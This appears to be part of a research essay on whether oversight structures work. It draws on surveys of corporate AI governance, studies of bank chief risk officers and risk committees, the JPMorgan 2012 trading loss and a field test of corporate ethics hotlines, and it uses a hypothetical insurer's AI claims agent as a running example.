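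Some of the disagreement must come from differences between companies and some from differences between the people answering. Putting the same question to the CISO, the CIO and the head of compliance at the same company would separate the two. It would also show how often two of them think they are responsible for AI oversight, or how often each thinks one of the others is.

### Oversight after launch

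The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit that settles disputes outside the courts. It also helps organizations with AI governance, so it has some interest in finding their current governance inadequate. The AAA's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) describes a survey that the research firm iResearch ran for it. The 500 respondents were senior legal and executive leaders in the United States and Canada, and 70% of their organizations had revenue of at least $1 billion.

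Of these organizations, 87% had AI principles or policies, but only 22% of respondents said that their governance worked effectively. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap* reports that 72% applied governance during development and testing, 44% when monitoring a system after launch, and 4% when retiring it. A third had a clear escalation process for a system that misbehaves, and 42% dealt with such incidents informally, case by case. Only 28% had a systematic way to change their rules based on what they learned from incidents.

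The hypothetical claims agent's errors begin after launch, when the vendor changes the language model, and more than half of the surveyed organizations didn't report governing that stage. Probably well under 44% would notice the undated photographs, because a respondent can truthfully report monitoring even if staff check only whether the system is running and who has access to it.

Answers about "monitoring" are also hard to interpret. The American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It* splits the same answers by how much each organization uses AI. Heavy users look far better on most measures. For example, 58% said their governance worked effectively, compared with 10% of moderate users and none of the limited users. But limited users were more likely than heavy users to report ongoing monitoring after launch.

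The AAA suggests that limited users may have fewer systems to watch, or may mean something different by monitoring. Both seem plausible. An insurer with one chatbot can have someone read its conversations every week and confidently report that it monitors its AI. An insurer with two hundred systems might closely watch the thirty most important ones and be less sure that it can report the same. The 44% is a share of organizations rather than systems, so it could rise while the share of AI decisions that anyone checks falls.

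These answers can also be checked against what companies publish. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice* describes an analysis of public disclosures by 2,972 companies, only 13% of which aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. The large gap between this figure and the AAA's 87% doesn't show that the AAA's respondents exaggerated, because a company can have an unpublished internal policy that follows no outside framework. The Conference Board's respondents also said that their companies had put their AI principles into practice mainly inside the organization, and less through external disclosures.

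Information about individual systems avoids some of these difficulties. *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) analysed 1,757 entries from the inventory US federal agencies keep of their AI uses. Most entries reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Systems with approval were more likely to be in operation, while those with substantive safeguards were less likely to be.

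Dos Santos and Mosconi found that sorting systems by risk did little to deepen the safeguards. This weakens one possible explanation, that agencies might attach safeguards mainly to dangerous systems, which would take longer to launch anyway. Dos Santos and Mosconi trace part of the problem to vendors, whose contracts and technology can limit an agency's ability to inspect or control the systems it buys. The insurer with the claims agent would have the same trouble. However, the government agencies were describing their own systems, and may have safeguards they didn't enter in the inventory.

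### Four types of governance

Most surveys ask whether a company has an AI committee or officer, but not whether that committee or officer has any power to act. Frimpong and Botchey (2026), in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, tried to measure both. Over seven months they searched company websites, job advertisements and annual reports for organizations that used AI or had some form of AI governance. They then sent a questionnaire to senior people at those organizations and encouraged them to forward it. They received 351 responses, each from a different organization, and 73% of those organizations were already using AI.

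Respondents said which of six roles their organization had, such as a chief AI officer, an algorithmic auditor or an AI governance committee. They rated the authority of the highest role on four levels, from highest to lowest: it can approve or veto AI systems, it gives influential advice, it handles only documentation and compliance, or it is symbolic. The options for resources ranged from a dedicated team of five or more people to nothing.

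Frimpong and Botchey combined these answers with the role's seniority, the breadth of its duties, the organization's use of AI and its rating of its own maturity. They then used a clustering method, which groups cases with similar answers, to identify four types.

| Type | Organizations | Average number of the six roles | Average authority | Average resources | Self-rated maturity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
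| Absent | 72 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Symbolic | 87 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 1.92 |
| Operational | 113 | 1.23 | 2.78 | 2.21 | 2.57 |
| Institutionalised | 79 | 1.76 | 3.51 | 3.10 | 3.81 |

In the operational type, working departments handle oversight with some authority and staff but weak support from senior management. The institutionalised type has more authority, more staff and stronger support from senior management.

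The "symbolic" label is misleading. Two-thirds of the organizations in that group had none of the six roles, so most hadn't adopted much of a structure, even for show. "Weak" might have been a better name. The number of types is also partly subjective, because the researchers chose the grouping that was easiest to interpret, and they describe it as a rough guide.

In the table, organizations with no AI roles rated the maturity of their own governance higher than the symbolic and operational groups rated theirs. Some may hardly use AI and reasonably feel they have little to govern. But people who have worked in an underfunded AI office also know what it fails to do, and respondents without such an office may never have had to notice similar gaps. If so, a company's self-rating could fall just as it begins to take oversight seriously.

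The answers about authority are more useful, because an overseer without authority can't change anything when a model starts to fail. Of the 285 people who answered the question, 58 said the highest AI role could approve or veto systems, and 95 said it only handled documentation or was symbolic. When asked whom the role reported to, 79 were not sure, and 48 named the chief risk officer, more than named any other executive or body.

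By the paper's own percentages, only about 214 organizations had any of the six roles, yet 285 people rated the authority of one. Some of these respondents must have been describing something else, perhaps an unlisted job or someone's informal duties. The questionnaire also covers only the power to veto a system before launch, not the power to restrict one that is already running, which the head of claims at the insurer would need. Frimpong and Botchey also asked about audits, bias monitoring and incident reporting, but they didn't use those answers to form the four types.

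### What became professional and what stayed difficult

Interviews can reveal what a ticked box means. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on responsible AI. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

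The earliest of these studies are now mainly of historical interest. Around 2019, a few enthusiasts did most of the oversight work, often without being asked. Developers found biases by accident or discussed them in casual conversation. In a 2019 interview study by Metcalf and colleagues, organizations told their staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Many developers had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them.

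By 2023 this had changed a good deal. Deng and colleagues found specialised jobs, established procedures for fairness testing, and steering committees that connect company principles with daily work. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. Documentation had also become routine, and at some companies good documentation counts in a person's performance review. Several studies describe teams that record systems' failures and users' complaints in internal databases. These databases are real progress toward oversight that tracks what the models do, because their contents change when a system gets worse.

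Other problems persisted through all those years, even though the job titles changed. In more than 120 of the studies, people responsible for this work lacked the necessary knowledge or training. A similar number reported that companies gave the work lower priority than building and launching products. More than 100 found the available guidelines and tools too general for the system in question. These counts show how often studies reported a problem, not how many companies have it.

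Checks can be ineffective when the staff who run them lack the knowledge to interpret the results. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure their software offered without understanding what the measures meant, then tried to use the ones they picked to show that the model was fair. In an earlier study, data scientists placed too much trust in charts meant to explain a model, and explained away behaviour that should have made them suspicious. A survey would have counted both groups as having carried out the checks.

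Even in regulated fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources, studies found that organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise and support to do it. This closely matches policy-practice decoupling, which Horneber's review also used to explain such failures.

Deng and colleagues warn about "symbolic compliance", in which an organization adopts committees, documents and reviews that satisfy regulators but do little to change its practices or risks. They think this may already be happening with responsible AI, and they recommend that regulators ask how a company acted on the risks it found rather than demand longer reports. In the interviews, practitioners likewise worried that their own work was turning into box-ticking, but they mostly blamed a lack of time and staff. Symbolic compliance can develop without anyone intending it, as Crilly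 and colleagues' muddling firms also showed.

The AAA concludes the opposite, that the failure "is not a resources problem". Only 6% of its respondents picked adequate resources as what most separates good governance from bad. The conclusions probably differ largely because the AAA surveyed executives, who set budgets, while most interview studies covered people who have to work within them. The AAA's respondents also named dedicated governance roles as a mark of effective organizations, and those roles cost money. Its conclusion therefore seems too strong, although a company could hire more people and still fail to give them any authority.

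### Product managers and ethics staff

A product manager decides what a product should do and coordinates the people who build it. In a 2023 interview study, Ali and colleagues found that companies' ethics specialists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. The specialists presented ethical changes as improvements in quality and tried to get involved early. Another 2023 study found that software engineers also saw product managers as the people they had to convince.

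Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada, about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most interviewees did not see themselves as decision-makers. They followed standards from above, assumed that other teams handled ethics, and left the hard decisions to more senior managers. One, given the pseudonym Peter, said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool as responsible.

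If engineers and ethics specialists expect the product manager to decide, and the product manager looks to other teams and superiors, a company can have several people involved in oversight and nobody who expects to make the decision. Frimpong and Botchey's 79 respondents who didn't know where the AI role reported could easily work at companies like this. Naming one accountable executive, as most of the CISOs in the IANS survey said their companies had done, probably won't help much if the staff who see the problems don't know when to involve that person.

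In the survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like. About 80% had taken at least one responsible step, most often protecting private data (47%). Fewer had audited a generative AI tool (25%) or done adversarial testing (14%), deliberately trying to make a system fail. The common steps were mostly ones that one person can take without delaying the product. Smith and colleagues found that audits and tests depended more on support and incentives from the organization. Interviewees said promotions went to people who shipped products.

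Respondents at companies with a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing as those at companies without one. The paper describes such practices as up to fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference because odds are not the same as probability. If 10% of respondents without a policy reported this testing, 14 times the odds would mean about 60% of those with one did, which is six times the share. Each respondent also reported both the policy and the testing, so someone who wanted to make their company look good could have said yes to both. And a company that cares about safety may write policies and test its systems without the first causing the second.

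One interviewee described a tool at his company that records the origin and licence of every piece of data in a product. Product managers enter a request, and once it is approved, its number goes into the product's record for security, compliance or accounting staff to consult. People do use this record, but it would not change if the product started giving wrong answers.

Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company sent the call for interviewees to its own employees and partners, promising that it wouldn't see their answers. Four-fifths of the interviewees worked in technology. The review by Deng and colleagues has a similar bias toward people who design and build AI. They list compliance officers, legal teams, procurement staff and executives among the groups researchers have studied too little, and these are the people most likely to oversee an AI system that an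 insurer has bought. Most of the 161 studies they reviewed concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI, so those studies contain little about agents that act on their own.

### The limits of self-report

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some combining methods. Only three observed people at work in a structured way, and only two were controlled experiments. Hardly any compared what people said about their oversight with what the AI systems did, and very few examined whether the systems got better or worse. This is partly because the reviewers left out research that tested tools without studying the people who use them.

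People sometimes give unflattering answers. Executives told the AAA that their governance mostly didn't work well, and practitioners told interviewers that they feared box-ticking. Interviews are therefore fairly good at finding gaps between policy and practice, since staff usually know when they have skipped a review and some will admit it if promised anonymity.

Means-ends decoupling is much harder to find with surveys and interviews. The adjusters whose form ignores dates would honestly report that they monitor the claims agent, and their manager would honestly report a working process with an escalation route that nobody has needed. An insurer whose adjusters caught the undated photographs could give the same answers in every survey described here, except that it might report more incidents, which might make it look worse.

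Respondents often lack the figures they would need to judge whether oversight works. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 61% of respondents named the lack of tangible metrics as a difficulty in reporting on AI governance, making it the most common difficulty. When an executive at a company without such metrics says that its oversight works, they may be relying on the absence of complaints or a good impression of the person in charge.

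Researchers could learn more about model behaviour from surveys by asking for facts that someone can check, such as how many wrong decisions a company's most important AI system made last month, who counted them, and when staff last restricted a system because of its results. Many respondents would be unable to answer the first question, and the number who couldn't would be worth publishing.

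## Natural experiments and statistical studies of bank risk officers

Surveys can show who holds an oversight post, but to find out whether the post changes anything, researchers need an outcome they can measure without asking the person in charge. Banks come closest to providing one, because outsiders can use share prices as a rough daily measure of risk. Shares in a bank that takes big risks tend to swing more. Many American banks chose to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) or set up a risk committee of the board, and a law later forced some of the others to do so.

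Simply comparing banks with and without a CRO would be misleading, however. CROs might appear to increase risk because banks that already take large risks hire them, or to reduce it because cautious banks do. The law helps because the banks it forced to hire a CRO had not chosen to do so for either reason.

### Banks that had to create the posts

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis. The act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. Under the rules that followed, banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer (CRO) who reported directly to the chief executive and the committee. The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to have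 experience in it. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Its main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a share's daily returns, or roughly the size of an ordinary day's movement. It used two methods to separate the effect of the new posts from everything else that happened to banks in those years.

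The first method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in volatility rather than levels. Volatility fell in every group of banks after the crisis, so a fall at banks with a new committee doesn't by itself show that the committee caused it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared that fall with the one at banks of the same size class that already had a committee when the law passed. Both groups went through the same recovery and faced many of the same new regulations, so a larger fall at the banks with new committees would suggest that the committees caused the difference.

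| Banks | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 that already had a committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| 14 that had to add one | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |
| 19 that already had a CRO | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| 4 that had to appoint one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

Volatility fell slightly more at the banks that didn't have to change anything, but chance could easily explain differences this small. After adjusting for size, profitability and other traits, the researchers found no effect of the committee on volatility. But the banks that had to appoint a CRO had higher volatility than the comparison predicted, by 23% of the median bank's volatility.

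This finding is weak evidence that CROs raise risk. It depends on four banks, and the effect vanished when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The effect probably vanished because share prices at banks that already had CROs swung more during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. The four banks with new CROs would then look worse by comparison even if those CROs did nothing.

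The second method, regression discontinuity, uses the law's arbitrary cut-off. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like a bank with $9 billion, but only the larger one must have a committee. If committees reduce risk, volatility should drop abruptly at $10 billion. Volatility averaged 1.9% in the size groups on either side of the line, and the adjusted estimates also showed no clear drop. This test used only about 70 yearly observations. The researchers couldn't run it for CROs because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion line.

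One measure, expected default frequency, did favour the committees. It is a commercial model's estimate of the chance that a bank will default within a year, and in some comparisons it fell more at the banks that had to add a committee. According to the paper's conclusion, this effect disappears when the crisis years are excluded. In the detailed results, however, it remains for committees of any kind, though not for those meeting the law's checkable conditions. The effect did disappear under the second method.

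The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), again found no evidence of a causal effect. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a summary they wrote for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers report that they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 variations of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them and significantly higher in 14%, with no significant effect in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few percent in each direction, which is less than the 14%, but the variations reuse the same small set of banks, so they are far from 120 separate findings.

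### What the bank data left out

With so few banks, a test could easily miss a real effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also tested tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days. A rough calculation from their 2019 figures suggests that the new committees could have cut tail risk by about a fifth, or raised it by about a tenth, without the test distinguishing the change from chance.

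The researchers also learned little from public filings about what the committees and CROs did. They could check whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but they could not objectively judge whether its members understood risk management, or whether a CRO had the right experience and actually reported to the chief executive and the committee. They suggest that some banks may have created the posts without giving them any power, although they wonder how likely this is in such a closely supervised industry.

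The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in a bank's filing did rise, from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. The increase was about as large at banks that already had committees as at banks that had to add them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell whether banks mentioned risk more often for appearance's sake or because they took oversight more seriously.

Lower volatility may be the wrong test of a risk committee. Banks make money by taking risks, and a board that trusts its figures may reasonably decide to take more. If some banks used their new committees to cut back and others used them to expand, average volatility would hardly change, even though the committees had influenced decisions at both groups of banks. The hypothetical insurer would have the same problem if it judged AI oversight by how few claims the agent pays on its own, since good oversight can also justify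 a higher payment limit.

### Strong and weak risk departments

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at how much standing the people in charge of risk had. They studied 72 large, publicly traded US banks, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From annual filings for 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a CRO or an equivalent
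- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined these facts into a risk management index. To avoid choosing each fact's weight themselves, they used principal component analysis, which sets the weights according to how the facts vary together across banks. A high score means that a bank has the traits that usually go together, which may or may not reduce risk.

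Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk departments had lower tail risk the following year. Tail risk here is the average loss on the worst days, which was 4.7%. When they compared banks with one another, a rise of one standard deviation in their index of risk department strength, roughly the step from an average bank to one in the top sixth, was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the same rise was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk, enough to reduce a 4.7% loss to about 4.1%. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis.

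Some of the crisis results were less solid. Banks with high scores seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

Reverse causation is a bigger concern for these findings than for the Dodd-Frank ones, because the banks chose how strong to make their risk departments. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation, but a bank that became more cautious after a bad year could cut its risks and promote its CRO at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli checked for this after the 1998 Russian financial crisis and found that the banks hit hardest did not strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did, so banks don't seem to react this way to every scare.

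Ellul and Yerramilli also used a test based on each bank's peers. Between 1998 and 2000, banks in general strengthened their risk departments. For each bank, they took the average improvement at other banks of similar size and used it to predict the strength of the bank's own department from 2001 onward. The predicted strength was still associated with lower tail risk, and a change in one bank's preferences can't explain what its peers did. The test isn't conclusive, because banks of similar size share regulators and lines of business, which could affect risk in other ways. They think that strong departments restrain risk, and that changes in a bank's preferences also affect both its risk and the strength of its department.

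The researchers could not tell which part of the index mattered most. When they replaced it with two separate measures, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither had a statistically clear link to tail risk within the same bank over time. An insurer therefore can't conclude that giving its head of AI oversight a raise would reduce wrong payments.

### Having a post and having power

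The two sets of results are compatible because Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly measured whether a post existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how important it was. Ellul and Yerramilli defined a CRO so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008. They counted, for example, a chief credit officer with company-wide duties. From then on, differences in the index could only come from rank, pay, expertise and meetings. A bank could comply with Dodd-Frank and still score badly on all four measures.

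The 14 banks that the law forced to form a committee were also too few to reveal an effect as small as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. Even a perfect study of them would show only the effect of forcing a committee on banks that had chosen not to have one. Some may have had good reason for that choice. A bank that mainly makes ordinary loans can follow its risks through its accounts, which its audit committee already checks, so a second committee may add little.

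Researchers have since compared large banks that set up committees before 2010 with those that waited until the law required it. In data for 2003 to 2018, they found no fall in risk at the banks that waited. At the banks that acted early, tail risk fell but volatility rose, so it is hard to say they became safer overall. The benefits were clearer at banks whose voluntary committees had more members with training or experience in finance or risk. Those banks had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took. The experts may not have caused this, since a bank that recruits them for its committee probably takes risk seriously in other ways. However, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that committees which financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect.

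The same research on voluntary and forced adopters included interviews with the chairs of 14 bank risk committees. The chairs dealt mainly with the CRO, often without the chief executive present, and insisted that they did more than approve management's proposals. But on average they estimated that regulatory matters took up just over half of their meeting time, so even a busy, well-informed committee can have only about half its time left for risks that no regulator has asked about.

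A CRO's reporting line may also matter. This is the closest these studies come to the question of where to place AI oversight. Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 where the CRO reported to the board, and that having a risk committee made no difference. Perhaps these CROs could warn directors without the chief executive softening the message. Or perhaps boards that were already paying attention asked to hear from the CRO directly, in which case changing the reporting line at another bank would achieve little.

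Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, in which mortgage lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers had lower default rates on the loans they made. Loan defaults are more useful here than share prices because they directly reflect the quality of the lender's decisions, much as wrong payments do for the claims agent. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks after regulators raised their standards, found a strong association between tail risk and whether boards used "risk appetite" practices, which set how much risk a bank is willing to take. Such a limit gives an overseer something definite to enforce, though banks that adopted these practices probably changed other things too.

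### How a risk officer could add risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argued that CROs had made banks more dangerous before the crisis. Regulators introduced rules in the early 2000s, and many banks responded by promoting a risk expert to CRO. Holdings of new and complicated derivatives then rose sharply. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, an interest rate or whether a borrower repays.

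According to a University of Toronto article about the research, Pernell and colleagues studied how the 157 largest US banks used derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer used substantially more of the riskiest types, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, but not more futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

Pernell and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first is that risk managers had an agenda of their own. They had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about disaster, and they responded by presenting themselves as able to increase profits. Their stated aim became to maximize returns for a given level of risk, so a bank that stayed well inside its limits seemed to be wasting an opportunity. In an American Sociological Association news release, Pernell explains that CROs saw derivatives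 as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits".

The second explanation is "organizational licensing". Psychologists call it moral licensing when a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Pernell and colleagues thought something similar happens in organizations. Once a bank had a CRO, trading desk managers could assume that someone else was looking after risk, and policed their own trades less.

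Both could happen with AI oversight. If a company judges its AI office by how many systems it helps to launch, the office may come to see a cautious payment limit as a waste. A head of claims who used to read a few of the agent's decisions every morning might stop once the company has an AI office, even if that office never looks at individual claims.

The evidence for the link between CROs and derivatives is stronger than the evidence for either explanation, and causation may run the other way. A bank that planned to expand into credit derivatives would have had good reason to hire a CRO first. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk departments the following year. The contrast with futures and forwards rules out a general enthusiasm for derivatives as the explanation, but a bank might still hire a CRO because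 it wanted to trade the new and difficult kinds.

The pattern did not appear in later data. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant rise in derivatives trading at the banks that Dodd-Frank forced to appoint a CRO, though again there were only four. Pernell herself says that CROs largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crisis, and that many Canadian banks had appointed CROs without getting into nearly the same trouble. So a CRO's effect may depend on what the CRO is trying to achieve, which can't be inferred from title, rank or pay. A powerful CRO who wants to take as much risk as the limit allows could do more harm than a weak one.

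### Independent checks on models

Banks also have long experience checking models. In banking, a model is usually a formula or program that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models, building on OCC advice from 2000.

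Under the 2011 guidance, banks should validate each model in proportion to its importance. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor it in use, and compare its estimates with what later happened. This includes models bought from vendors, even if the vendor won't reveal how they work. Comparing estimates with outcomes then matters more, because the bank can do it without seeing the code.

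The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. According to the guidance, this takes the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. Validators whose bonuses depend on launching the model have poor incentives. A separate compliance team may have better incentives but lack the mathematical skill. Even a skilled, independent validator achieves little if the trading desk can ignore the report.

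This definition is stricter than a rule about which department should do the work. It treats separation from the model's developers as one way to get honest criticism, and it requires that criticism to have an effect.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have to manage the risks of these systems, but the best-established American guidance on testing models now leaves out the kind of system the hypothetical insurer uses.

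### JPMorgan's loss in 2012

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare money. The bank had both a CRO and a board risk committee at the time, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes. It also had a group that reviewed models, and the 2011 guidance was already in force.

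A US Senate subcommittee published its investigation of the trades in March 2013. Much of it concerns value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012 the unit's growing bets on credit derivatives pushed this figure above its limit. Later that month the bank switched the unit to a new model, which cut the reported figure by about half. This ended the breach without making the trades any safer, and the traders kept adding to them.

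JPMorgan's model reviewers approved the new model even though the unit ran it through spreadsheets with manual data entry. The bank's own investigation later found that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look less risky.

Other measures did show the danger. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits involving the unit's trades in the first four months of 2012. Managers generally raised the limits, disputed the measures or let the breaches continue. A risk officer in the unit dismissed the numbers as garbage when one measure jumped to a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, close to the final loss of about $6.2 billion.

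JPMorgan's records therefore tracked the trades, but its decisions mostly did not respond to them. More reports would hardly have helped, since the existing ones already contained the right warning. The bank lacked someone able and willing to make the traders cut their positions when they broke a limit. At the insurer, the claims department might likewise persuade everyone that a rising error count came from a faulty measure. Sometimes a measure is faulty and should be changed, so a sensible rule might be to keep the old measure running alongside the new one, and to leave the limit in force until someone outside the department has explained the difference.

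This one loss is too little evidence for Bank Director to answer its own question with "no". Trades that a CRO stopped don't end up in Senate reports, and banks without a CRO also lost a good deal of money. The case shows that a large, well-staffed bank can have every recommended structure and still fail to act on what its own people have measured.

### From banks to AI oversight

The difference between having an oversight post and giving it power probably matters for AI too, because it doesn't depend on banking. The Dodd-Frank studies, like most surveys of AI oversight, mainly recorded whether a post existed, and they found little effect. Surveys could ask about rank, pay, expertise and frequency of meetings almost as easily. Frimpong and Botchey's survey covered authority but not how the AI systems performed, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli had data on both power and results.

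A similar study of AI officers would need an outcome other than share-price volatility. Share prices reflect everything a bank does, and they might stay just as volatile under a good CRO. Wrong payments by an AI claims agent are easier to interpret, since hardly anyone would argue that an insurer should make more of them. But only the insurer could count them, whereas outsiders can follow a bank's share price every day. A law that required AI officers only at insurers above a certain size would create a natural experiment much like Dodd-Frank's. Researchers would learn little from it unless insurers above and below that size had started counting errors before the law took effect.

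Banks' experience with validation applies less well to the insurer's agent. A bank usually knows when it replaces a credit model, but the insurer's vendor may replace the language model inside the agent between two reviews without the insurer knowing. Even a thorough validation in January would then be out of date by March. Comparing the agent's payments with an adjuster's recalculations would still work if done often enough.

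These studies provide almost no evidence about which department should have the job. They compare banks with and without a CRO, or with stronger and weaker CROs, but never compare compliance, IT and security doing the same task. Organizational licensing, however, could occur wherever a company puts AI oversight, and a company could check for it with little effort. Before opening an AI office, the insurer could record how often claims staff question or overrule the agent, then keep counting for a few months after the office opens. If the number fell while the agent's error rate stayed the same, the new office would have to catch at least as many mistakes as the claims staff had stopped catching to leave customers no worse off.

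## Panel studies and field tests of compliance departments

Share prices reflect the work of a bank's chief risk officer only indirectly. Compliance departments are easier to test because an outsider can try some of the services they promise. A common one is the integrity hotline, a phone number, web page or email address that employees can use to report suspected misconduct or ask whether something is allowed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 effectively requires publicly traded American companies to accept anonymous reports about accounting, and prosecutors may count a hotline in a company's favour. Companies therefore have good reason to list a hotline in their code of conduct, even if nobody answers it.

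### A test of nearly 250 hotlines

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, randomly selected 250 companies from 685 large and mid-sized American ones and sent nearly all of them four messages, in random order, over two months in 2017. One message concerned a city council member who wanted to use the company's parking lot for his child's school and might later influence zoning decisions affecting the company. Another concerned invoices that someone was holding back. In a third, the writer had seen a photograph of a co-worker with a swastika sign at a neo-Nazi rally. In a fourth, a manager was assigning a client's account to staff who drank with the client, and the writer abstained from alcohol for religious reasons.

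Experienced compliance officers checked the messages for realism and found the first drafts too precise, so Soltes made the wording rougher. Each message asked the company what to do, because a question calls for a reply. Companies rarely tell people who report misconduct what came of it, so an accusation alone would have shown him very little. He gave each company two weeks to reply and ignored automatic acknowledgements.

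Soltes also tested the channels by calling the lines and following the web links. 20% of the companies had an obstacle in at least one channel. Some lines were disconnected, some e-mails bounced, and some links led to the company's home page. One employee didn't know that hers was the hotline number. She later used caller ID to call Soltes back and offer to take his report, which was meant to be anonymous. Another company's anonymous hotline accepted e-mails only from company accounts.

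When a message did get through, the company usually answered. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes 2020), the published version of the study, reports that about 10% of companies failed to respond in time. This figure and the 20% come from different tests, so they can't be added together. The high response rate counts against the view that companies set up hotlines only to protect themselves in court.

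Most of the obstacles seem to result from neglect. Soltes suggests that many of these hotlines once worked and then deteriorated, and companies with stronger predicted financial controls were more likely to have obstacles. The 13% of companies whose codes discouraged anonymous reports are harder to excuse. They tended to have weaker predicted controls and more recent violations. They may have wanted names because anonymous reports are harder to investigate, but employees with something serious to report are the most likely to fear giving their names.

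A company could answer every message promptly and still give its staff poor advice. Forty-six companies answered the parking question without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One ethics office welcomed the chance to support the community, while another company said its policies prohibited the favour as a possible improper payment. Some companies treated the delayed invoices as financial fraud, others treated them as ordinary cash management, and two sent the writer to human resources. Soltes had kept the invoice message vague on purpose, so some of this disagreement is reasonable.

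A review of these companies' policies would have found a hotline at almost all of them, but Soltes learned more by submitting a known problem to the hotlines and tracking the response. According to him, auditors' usual duties didn't include checking that a hotline works, and regulators hadn't checked either. He proposed that the FBI call a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one.

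The hypothetical insurer could test its AI oversight in the same way. Someone outside the oversight team could add a few invented claims with undated photographs to the agent's queue, then record whether the agent pays them and, if it does, how many days pass before an overseer notices. Someone reviewing the policy would find a weekly check whether or not the adjusters' form had a question about dates. The invented claims would reveal a missing question within a week or two.

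### After someone answers

Soltes did not continue the conversations, so his study ends before a company investigates and someone has to stop. A forensic audit manager at ADT, a home security company, wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the ones worth pursuing. The company later found more than seven calls over two years about one theft scheme, which cost over $100,000. Properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

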